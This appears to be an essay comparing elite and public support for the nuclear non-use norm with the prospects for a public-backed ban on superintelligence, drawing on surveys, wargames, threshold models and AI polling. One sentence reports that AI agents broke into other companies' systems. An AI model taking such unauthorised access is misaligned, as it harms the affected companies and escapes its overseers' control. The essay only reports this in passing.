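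Many of the German questions were also about alliance policy rather than a decision to attack. Onderco and Smetana note in *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* that experts disagree about the American weapons in Europe, with some seeing little military use in them and others thinking they deter Russia. A legislator who wants to keep the weapons as a deterrent may be just as opposed to using them as a citizen who wants them removed.

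Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) asked British members of parliament and citizens about military strikes and found substantial gaps between the two groups in support for using both nuclear and chemical weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*. The chemical result suggests that the gap is not specific to nuclear weapons. Legislators may differ from citizens in how they think about prohibited or stigmatised weapons in general, or about the use of force.

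None of these samples included a president or prime minister deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Legislators in particular would have little say over a nuclear strike during a war. Researchers cannot easily survey the few people who would make that decision, but records exist of how some of their predecessors behaved in simulated crises.

### Officials in simulated wars

In a political-military wargame, teams play the governments in an invented crisis and decide what to do as it develops. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of games in which senior American officials faced scenarios of possible nuclear war. The officials decided not to launch nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

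According to Ludvik (2019, *Article Review 120*), Pauly's study covers twenty-six games held between 1958 and 1972, against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason that players gave for restraint: deterrence (fear of retaliation), practicality (lack of military need), reputation, ethics, and the danger of setting a precedent. Players could give several reasons in the same game.

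| Reason for restraint | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

If senior officials had thought nuclear use morally unthinkable, they would probably have said so more often. Ludvik concludes that most policymakers hardly shared a nuclear taboo, if there was one. The low figure for precedent is also surprising, because fear of setting one seems to have been the main reason ordinary Americans opposed the strike on Syria in the 2013 experiment. Perhaps officials in the 1960s expected the Soviet Union to decide for itself, whatever the United States had done. There was also much less of a tradition to break after only fifteen or twenty years without nuclear use.

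The game records have an advantage over surveys because players had to defend their choices to colleagues and explain them afterwards. Some players had also faced real nuclear crises or soon would, including McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling were.

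But players in a wargame know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless, in which case their restraint is more impressive. It could also encourage them to show the caution their superiors want to see. Wargames are better evidence of which arguments officials considered respectable, and of whether they could find a use for nuclear weapons, than of what they would have done after losing an army in a real war.

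How much a refusal means also depends on the scenario. Ludvik points out that the appendix to Pauly's study gives only "Poland crisis" as its description of the game POLEX I. If the crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO's forces stayed out, nobody would have expected a nuclear strike. The game DETEX is more informative. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, yet the players did not see how nuclear bombing could deter further attack.

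The people who write the scenarios bring their own expectations to them. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) is a history of wargaming in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. It stresses how much thinking about nuclear weapons there depended on whether people considered nuclear war possible, probable or almost inevitable. Many people at RAND had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few treated the subject lightly.

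The title of that history also suggests a weakness in counting the reasons players gave. An officer who is appalled by a nuclear strike may warn about escalation instead, because he knows his colleagues will listen more readily to that. Pauly's count of three games with ethical arguments may therefore understate how often moral feeling influenced the players. Separately, Ludvik objects that roughly a quarter of the classifications are debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for instance, players said both that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons and that they feared escalation. Pauly classified this as deterrence alone, although practicality would have fitted too.

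These doubts affect the reasons for restraint more than the restraint itself. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Wargames thus showed a gap between elites and other people half a century before Logan found one in surveys.

### Do elites really think differently?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer is sceptical of such gaps in general. In the abstract of a study published in 2022, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he argues that political scientists overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions and misunderstand why the two groups' political attitudes differ. He thinks many gaps in attitudes come more from elites' different demographic make-up than from their expertise.

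Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both elites and ordinary people. For each one, he tested whether a change in the scenario affected the two groups by different amounts. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effects differed significantly in 39 of his 162 comparisons, or 24 per cent. Some differences will look significant by chance among so many comparisons, and only 19 remained significant after a correction for this.

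He also compared attitudes using surveys from 1975 to 2018 of 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the public. He measured how closely the two groups agreed about which policies deserve more or less support, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90.

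Guntermann and Lenz reanalyzed the experiments with stricter rules, removing 23 comparisons that did not test a genuine political treatment and pooling others that were very similar. Kertzer's main finding survived, but they noticed that most of the experiments had barely affected anyone. If a change in the scenario affects neither elites nor citizens, the two groups will appear to respond alike, so we learn little from the similarity.

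| Comparisons included | Number | Elites and public differ after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| After exclusions and pooling | 90 | 23% |
| Only treatments that moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only treatments that moved elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows are not reliable estimates of the true rate either. Selecting cases where one group reacted strongly tends to favour cases where the groups differ, and about thirty comparisons is a small number to generalise from. The rows do show that Kertzer's low figure depends heavily on experiments that had little effect.

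Even if Kertzer's results are right, they are compatible with Logan's. When more soldiers' lives are at stake, officers and citizens might become more willing to use nuclear weapons by the same amount, even if officers were much less willing to begin with. Kertzer's analysis of experiments would then show no difference, although officers might refuse a strike that most citizens would accept. A correlation can also hide such a gap, since it would still be perfect if elites were twenty points less favourable than the public to every policy.

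His argument is a more serious challenge to Logan's explanation. Officers and strategists are more often male and better educated than the public, and these differences might account for some of their reluctance. In the recent Iran experiments, women were at least as willing as men to support a nuclear strike when American soldiers' lives were at stake, so a mostly male group might seem more cautious than the public simply because it includes fewer women. Age could instead hide part of a gap, because older Americans were more supportive of a strike and senior officials tend to be older.

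Elites do not seem to be generally more ethical than citizens. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments by Risse and Steinert on how citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany view selling arms abroad. Human rights violations and benefits to the seller's own country both affected support, but the researchers found no evidence that the two groups weighed ethics against benefits differently. If elites are more reluctant about nuclear weapons, the reason probably has to do with those weapons, or with war, rather than a stronger conscience.

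### Moral, strategic and reputational reasons

An official who thinks a nuclear strike would be wrong gives the same survey answer as one who thinks it would be futile. Their answers would differ if a strike were likely to succeed militarily at low risk, because that should weaken strategic reluctance but not a taboo.

Newer weapons make this a practical question. Lieber and Press estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos with existing long-range missiles would kill three to four million people, and that accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons might reduce the toll to as few as 700. An official who objects to killing civilians could drop that objection for the second kind of attack. So could an official who fears massive retaliation, if he believes a limited strike will provoke a limited response. Only someone who objects to nuclear weapons as such would oppose both attacks equally.

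Statements by American officials suggest that consequences weigh heavily in their thinking. William Perry, a former defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. In the same year James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, accepted that greater precision might make the weapons more usable. Perry's refusal is as firm as any taboo, but he justified it by the size of the catastrophe, and Cartwright was considering weapons that might not cause a catastrophe.

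The political scientist T. V. Paul describes a "tradition" of non-use, which fits such officials better than a taboo does. Ludvik counts Paul's 2009 book among the works that question the strength of moral inhibitions. Paul argues that leaders hold back because being the first to use the bomb again would damage their reputation, partly through public disapproval. Each crisis that ends without nuclear use then strengthens the practice. A tradition discourages leaders from ordering a strike, but one who is desperate enough may decide to accept the damage to their reputation.

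Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain restraint towards countries that have no nuclear weapons, although some have allies that do. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, considers what else might stop a leader from using nuclear weapons against such a country. Other states might impose severe economic sanctions on the attacker's allies and partners. They might also see the strike as a sign of weakness, especially if it failed to achieve its purpose. A leader who cares about his legacy might not want to be remembered for it.

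Only some of these worries are evidence of a norm. Fear of looking weak is not, because it is about how others judge a country's strength. But a leader who holds back for fear of condemnation is acting on a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, so he is following a norm even if he has no moral objection of his own. Pauly's players had this fear, since they worried about getting a reputation as warmongers. Ludvik is therefore right that the wargames lend little support to a taboo, but the eight games in which players worried about reputation are evidence for a norm.

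They are also evidence that elites do not uphold that norm by themselves. A reputation depends on what other people think, and those people may include foreign governments, allies, journalists and voters. If officials hold back because they expect blame, the norm depends partly on the people they expect to blame them. If officials overestimate that blame, correct information could weaken their restraint. British and American government employees did become more willing to recommend a first strike on Iran when researchers told them that the public favoured one.

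Some political scientists think of norms as arguments that people use against one another, rather than as fixed barriers, so the outcome depends on who wins. In 1949, when the American navy and air force were competing for Congress's support for rival nuclear strategies, they appealed to the protection of civilians and to the right of self-defence. An official could use either of these respectable principles to argue for a small, accurate nuclear weapon. On this view, elite reluctance is less secure than surveys imply, because the same officials might give different answers after a colleague had made a good moral case for a strike.

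Knopf (2024) argues in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace* that the usual explanations cannot fully account for the absence of nuclear war. He puts more weight on leaders' emotions, specifically a healthy fear of nuclear war and the hope of preventing it, and thinks civil society has helped create both. If he is right, even officials who are cautious for strategic reasons may have gotten some of their fear from campaigners who described what the weapons do.

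### Who created the taboo?

Most American leaders did not set out to create a taboo, and several expected nuclear weapons to become accepted. In 1956 Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. Two years later General James Gavin, who had promoted tactical nuclear weapons in the army, wrote that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Tannenwald observes that there was long precedent for this view, since armies had usually come to accept new weapons once somebody introduced them.

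The American public did not begin with a taboo either. Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and the early protests came only from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. Tannenwald writes that atomic bombs did not particularly bother the public for the next five years, and radiation did not become a major concern until the 1950s. Approval of the bombings later fell, but this may partly be a result of the taboo rather than a cause of it, because people who grew up hearing that nuclear weapons are uniquely terrible would judge their first use more harshly.

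Tannenwald describes four ways in which the taboo developed:

- Social movements and international organisations put pressure on governments.
- States tried to discredit weapons that gave their rivals an advantage.
- Individual leaders chose restraint, out of conscience or because they doubted the weapons' usefulness.
- Non-use, whatever its cause in each case, gradually became a custom and then an obligation.

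Ordinary people have a direct role only in the first of these. The last is close to Paul's tradition, and it allows a norm to grow out of restraint that began for nonmoral reasons, such as a shortage of bombs.

Concern about public disapproval of the bomb appeared well before there was much disapproval to measure. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, argued for alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan. The scientists hoped that the bomb might become like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but largely left unused in the Second, and they expected the public to disapprove of it. After the war, as reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, some American officials worried that people would compare the bomb to poison gas. Fearing this reaction, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the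 bomb, ran a sustained campaign to play down the evidence.

Officials also helped draw the line between nuclear and other weapons, sometimes without meaning to. In November 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush drafted a declaration calling for the elimination of atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". He later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. The United Nations used the same wording in its first resolution, and in 1948 one of its commissions adopted a formal definition of "weapons of mass destruction" that listed atomic weapons first. Opponents of the bomb could then place it in a separate category from ordinary explosives.

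Popular opposition then grew, mostly outside the United States. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima defied the American occupation's rules and held the first rally to demand the abolition of the atomic bomb. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition for a ban, which quickly gathered 500 million signatures. The petition served the Soviet Union, which had far fewer bombs than the United States and wanted to discredit them, but it also appealed widely to people with no interest in helping Moscow. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet government proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons while it built its own. Most Western governments rejected any such ban without verified disarmament. But both superpowers felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to look legitimate, which helped keep the case against the bomb under discussion.

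The Korean War, which began in 1950, was the first test of whether any of this affected decisions. Truman recoiled from using atomic weapons there. One American official noted that even if an atomic attack achieved the same military results as a conventional one, its effect on world opinion would be vastly different. Many in the Eisenhower administration later thought the bomb could halt the Chinese advance. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that concern about the public reaction at home and abroad held Eisenhower back. It calls the common view that deterrence explains non-use "either wrong or incomplete". Neither China nor North Korea had nuclear weapons of its own to deter an attack.

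She makes a similar case about Vietnam, where the United States lost a long war to an opponent without nuclear weapons and did not use its own. She counts public opposition to nuclear use among the main constraints on American leaders in both wars. Her evidence is what officials said and wrote while they were deciding, which is more direct than surveys of later officials.

However, the Soviet Union supported the other side in both wars, and China had its own bomb from 1964, so fear of a wider nuclear war is hard to exclude as a reason for restraint. Officials who opposed a strike for military reasons might also have cited world opinion as a convenient extra argument. When officials played SIGMA I 64, a 1964 game about Vietnam that Pauly studied, the only reason they gave for restraint was lack of military need. This was a single game, played before the United States sent large numbers of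 ground troops, but it shows that officials could reject using the bomb in Vietnam without mentioning public opinion.

Much of the opinion that mattered in the Korean War was also foreign. Five years before the war, most Americans had approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the large protests over fallout from weapons tests mostly came after it ended. Truman's horror at the bomb and the expected reaction of allies and Asian countries seem to explain the early restraint better than pressure from American voters. By the Vietnam War, the movement against nuclear weapons had been active for more than a decade, so domestic pressure is a more plausible explanation there.

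On this history, the nuclear taboo came from parts of both the elite and the public. Some leaders contributed to it while others in the same governments fought it. The popular contribution came from organised campaigners and from people in many countries, who for a long time lacked majority support in the United States. They also had help from governments that did not have to give anything up. Countries without nuclear weapons lost nothing by condemning the weapons, and the Soviet Union stood to gain.

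### Why recent surveys cannot identify the founders

The survey experiments that began in 2013, including Logan's survey of officers, measure the opinions of people who grew up with the norm already in place. Few respondents were adults during the Korean War. Their answers could be the same whether the taboo began with leaders or with the public. If leaders invented the taboo and never persuaded the public, today's officers would be more reluctant than today's citizens to use nuclear weapons. The same gap would appear if protesters had forced the taboo on unwilling leaders, and governments had then written it into treaties, doctrine and officer training while the public lost interest.

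There is some reason to take the second history seriously. Logan finds that citizens are more reluctant to support the use of nuclear weapons when these weapons matter to them, and they mattered much more in some periods, such as the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. A survey from a decade when they mattered less may therefore greatly underestimate how strongly the public felt while the norm was forming. Respondents today can also approve of a nuclear strike in a story partly because they have never had to fear one as people did in 1962.

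A survey average can also hide the minority of activists who put pressure on the government. A movement can have enough committed members to do this even when most of the population is indifferent or mildly opposed. A poll counts a campaigner who spends her weekends at demonstrations the same as someone who has never thought about the subject. If about one in ten Americans had cared intensely about the bomb in 1958, a survey experiment like those of the past decade would have found a weak public norm, even though politicians might have felt considerable pressure.

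Evidence about how the taboo began has to come from the period itself. The 1945 polls do, and they rule out the idea that it began as the view of an American majority. The Stanford games are the closest available comparison of elites and the public from the years when, on Tannenwald's account, the taboo was becoming established. The undergraduates' lack of caution counts against the idea that officials were merely catching up with everyone else. But unlike the officials they were imitating, the students had no voters, allies or historians to answer to.

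## What does the nuclear case imply when the public wants the ban?

It is tempting to extend the nuclear evidence to superintelligence in three steps:

1. Leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, although much of the public would have let them.
2. So elites, rather than the public, carry the norm against nuclear use.
3. So a ban that elites reject cannot become a norm, however many people want it.

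Logan moves cautiously from step 1 to step 2, writing only that non-use "may depend on elite restraint". *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on nuclear non-use, gives fear of retaliation as one of the two usual explanations. To the extent that fear explains the record, no one is upholding a norm. Where leaders do follow a norm, people outside the government help to enforce it.

Step 2 is therefore shaky. But even if it is true, step 3 does not follow.

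### Sufficient or necessary?

Elites and the public can each be for or against restraint, which gives four combinations.

| | Public would accept the act | Public wants restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Elites want restraint | Nuclear weapons, going by recent survey experiments. Nobody has used them since 1945. | Both groups agree, so restraint would not show whose view mattered. |
| Elites want to go ahead | Japan in August 1945. Truman used the bomb and most Americans approved. | Superintelligence. No government has banned it so far. |

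The nuclear evidence comes from the top left box. At most, it shows that elite restraint can be sufficient, because leaders held back even though the public didn't insist on it. To show that elite restraint is necessary, we would need cases where the public wanted restraint, elites did not, and the public always failed. Those cases belong in the bottom right box, which the nuclear experiments don't directly test.

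The nuclear case counts against the rule that restraint requires support from both elites and the public, and against the rule that the public alone decides. It fits equally well with the rule that elites alone decide and the rule that support from either group is enough. Hiroshima doesn't help us choose between these last two, because neither group wanted restraint in 1945 and both rules predict the bombing. They disagree only about the bottom right box, where the public wants a ban and elites don't. There, the rule that elites decide predicts no ban, while the rule that either group is enough predicts one.

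Superintelligence has not been banned so far, which is some evidence that elites decide. However, this evidence comes from AI, not nuclear weapons, and it is early, since a norm can take decades to reach its tipping point, as women's suffrage did.

Even the claim that elite restraint is sufficient applies only when public pressure for a nuclear strike is weak. Most respondents in the Iran experiment would have forgiven a strike rather than demanded one, so a president who held back would have taken little political risk. The reverse of the AI case would be a president who refused to launch a nuclear strike that the public demanded.

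The elites in the AI case also disagree about how fast development should go. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the main American AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to an accord on superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. But two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants legislation to slow development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Many elites thus accept that development may need to slow, but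 few accept a ban.

### How a ban on AI differs from not using a bomb

A president can comply with the norm against nuclear use by doing nothing, but a ban on superintelligence would require companies to stop work they are already paying for. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI build-out is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on it. If Congress does nothing, development continues. The caution and delay that help to protect the nuclear norm therefore work against an AI ban, and elites can defeat the ban without arguing against it.

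The number of people who have to hold back is different too. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, while Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". But non-use has also required restraint from every other nuclear-armed government. The more important difference is how much an actor loses by holding back while others don't. A government that refrains from a strike usually loses nothing to rivals who are also refraining, and in most years it has no war in which it would want to use the bomb. An AI company that stops falls further behind for as long as its rivals continue.

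Anthropic described this problem in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The company warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos (Quartz, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

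The law, however, gives supporters of an AI ban an advantage that opponents of nuclear use have never had. A state can order a company to stop and punish it if it refuses. Congress could in principle restrict the president's power to order a first strike, but no authority above the state can enforce such a rule on a nuclear power. Even OpenAI argued, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards. The White House accord is voluntary, but officials were considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

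This advantage is mostly domestic. American law cannot stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China, and a ban covering both countries would depend on their governments' restraint, much as nuclear non-use does.

The two sets of surveys also measure different attitudes. Respondents who approved of bombing Mashhad were reacting to a hypothetical war, while people polled about superintelligence are mostly saying, in peacetime, what the rule should be. Clear majorities of Americans favoured a ban when asked the most similar nuclear questions, which were about the prohibition treaty and the law on bombing populated areas.

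By that measure, the public wants restraint in both cases, and nuclear weapons move to the right-hand column of the table. Because the American government has not joined the treaty, a complete ban on nuclear weapons falls in the same box as superintelligence for the United States. Step 1 of the argument depends heavily on which survey question one picks. An AI question comparable to the Iran experiment would be whether people would forgive a president who let American companies build superintelligence because China was about to.

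### Five developers who are waiting for one another

Companies may fail to stop even if each would be willing to under some condition. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows how to work out when this happens. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he does. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins him, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the crowd is almost identical, but no one joins the first person.

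Suppose five AI developers will stop building superintelligence once 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 others, respectively, have stopped. None has a threshold of zero, so none will stop first. A poll in which 90 per cent of the public favoured a ban would make no difference unless it changed a developer's threshold or led to a law. Granovetter thought threshold models were especially useful for cases like this, where average preferences strongly favour an action that nobody takes.

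Suppose that a law, or a very costly boycott, forces E to stop. One developer has now stopped, which is enough for A. Then two have stopped, which is enough for B, and C and D follow in the same way. All five stop, although only one of them was under compulsion. The result depends on which developer that is, and on everyone else's threshold:

| Thresholds of A, B, C, D, E | Forced to stop | Developers who end up stopping |
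|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | A | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | C | A, B, C |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | D or E | all five |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | E | E |
| 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | E | A, B, E |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | any one | that one |

Forcing A to stop achieves very little, because A was already the closest to stopping. If A's threshold rises from 1 to 2, forcing E no longer works, for the same reason that the riot ended early. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition for a cascade to reach all N members of a group. For every number L from zero to N − 1, more than L members must have a threshold of L or less. A developer that the law forces to stop counts as having a threshold of zero.

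Public pressure could also lower thresholds without a law. If it lowered all five by one, to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, A would stop without waiting for another company, and the others would follow. If it lowered only A's threshold, to zero, A would stop alone. In this example, campaigners would do better to put mild pressure on the whole industry than to concentrate on the company most likely to listen.

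Some real developers have described their thresholds, which are higher than most of those in the example. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In its June statement, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If all five developers in the example would likewise pause only once the other four had, a law would have to stop four of them before the fifth followed.

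Anthropic used to be closer to a threshold of zero. It had promised to stop training models that reached a given level of capability unless it could be certain they would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this promise, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem and argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

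Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so its behaviour may not follow a simple threshold.

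In the threshold model, developers watch one another and move in turn. If they instead agreed to stop together, the agreement could work even if all five had a threshold of 4, since each would see the other four stopping. But they would need a way to check that everyone had stopped. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will require government support.

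Macy and Evtushenko show that chance can help too, because someone may act before their threshold is met and set off the rest. This works much better in large groups than in small ones, so it offers little hope for an industry with a handful of leading companies. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke into at least two other companies' systems in July 2026, but no general halt followed.

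If a law did start a cascade, most developers would accept the ban after it began rather than before. A majority could start a norm this way against the wishes of the most reluctant companies, though legislators would still have to pass the law.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Governments might also adopt a ban for reasons of their own. Critics of a moratorium usually argue that no government would, because if the United States stopped, China could carry on and win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that whether governments would adopt a ban depends on how bad leaders think losing control of superintelligence would be.

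In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of C, in the same units. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. Racing against a rival that pauses makes a state more likely to win. If the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, its chance rises from 50 to about 82 per cent under their formulas.

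A state whose rival pauses does best to pause as well if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and q is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ and measures how much racing speeds a state up, where σ is the technological uncertainty. If the rival races, the state should still pause if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

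For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Bicchieri's table of a dilemma with a norm in place has the same structure. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

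A C of 1.6 is low if losing control could mean human extinction. A government that took the 15 per cent risk seriously would probably have a higher C already, and its main problem would then be trust. But a government that thought racing carried only a 2 per cent risk would need a C of about 3.5 before it paused alongside its rival, even though racing would then bring less of a speed advantage in the model. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and leaders may not believe it.

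The "moratorium" in the model is also milder than a lasting ban. The pause removes all the risk, and one of the two states still ends up winning, so neither gives up its chance at the prize. A ban that might never end would offer them less. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

The paper argues that governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cites the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. These steps show concern, but none of them required a government to give up a lead over its rivals. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's optimistic account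 of the trend against what governments have done, though it is no objection to the mathematics.

A moratorium that two governments adopted purely out of fear would not yet be a norm, though it might become one through custom, as Tannenwald argues nuclear non-use did. The model treats each state as a single actor, so the public has no direct role in it, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments also have to think about the next election. If voters punished a government for racing, it would have a reason to pause even if it thought the danger was small.

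## How firm is the majority for banning superintelligence?

Voters will punish a government for racing to build superintelligence only if enough of them want restraint and still want it after hearing its downsides. Majorities of Americans have favoured restraint in many polls since 2025. But pollsters have asked about different policies, including a permanent ban, a temporary ban, a pause, safety rules and a slower pace. They have also asked about different kinds of AI, from anything better than today's systems to machines far beyond human ability. Support for some kind of ban ranges from 21 to 68 per cent, depending on the question.

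### Waiting for proof or never building it

In online interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64 per cent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI without proof that it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute published these results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

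The 64 per cent is a majority for waiting, but support for a permanent ban fell far short of a majority. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own account of the survey, reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI. The other 34 per cent would allow it once the proof existed.

Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, which is reasonably balanced. For "expert-level" AI, which would only equal skilled professionals, 17 per cent said never and 40 per cent wanted to wait for proof. Many more rejected superhuman AI outright, so people seem to have paid attention to the descriptions.

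The 5 per cent figure understates support for the status quo, because another 11 per cent or so thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is roughly what they are doing.

Bryson Gillette also asked about several approaches to advanced AI, one at a time. Some 73 per cent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent supported both. These answers are consistent if someone wants a pause now and slow development later. But among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, a pause was the second most popular approach, and 39 per cent supported unrestricted development. Some respondents probably agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which inflates support for every proposal.

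The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issue, and its October 2025 statement demanded a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Because the statement makes public support a condition for going ahead, a poll that shows the public unconvinced is useful to the campaign. That is a reason to compare the numbers with other pollsters' results, though not to think they are wrong.

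### A pause and a ban in one question

The highest figure comes from September 2026, shortly after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans.

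The proposal combined a pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. It had 68 per cent support, but only 30 per cent had said "never" a year earlier. Either opinion had hardened sharply, or many supporters didn't much like the permanent part. The second explanation seems likelier, although there was a lot of alarming news about AI during that year.

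The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the Future of Life Institute's poll did. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as those that exceed it. Systems that match human performance are close to what the poll called expert-level AI, which only 17 per cent of respondents wanted to rule out for good. Voters who think of superintelligence as something far beyond human ability may not realise how much the bill would prohibit.

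### Three policies, two at a time

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, ran the most informative survey on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies in pairs. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

- **No regulation.** Users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and its producers would face no additional rules.
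- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including ones that stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
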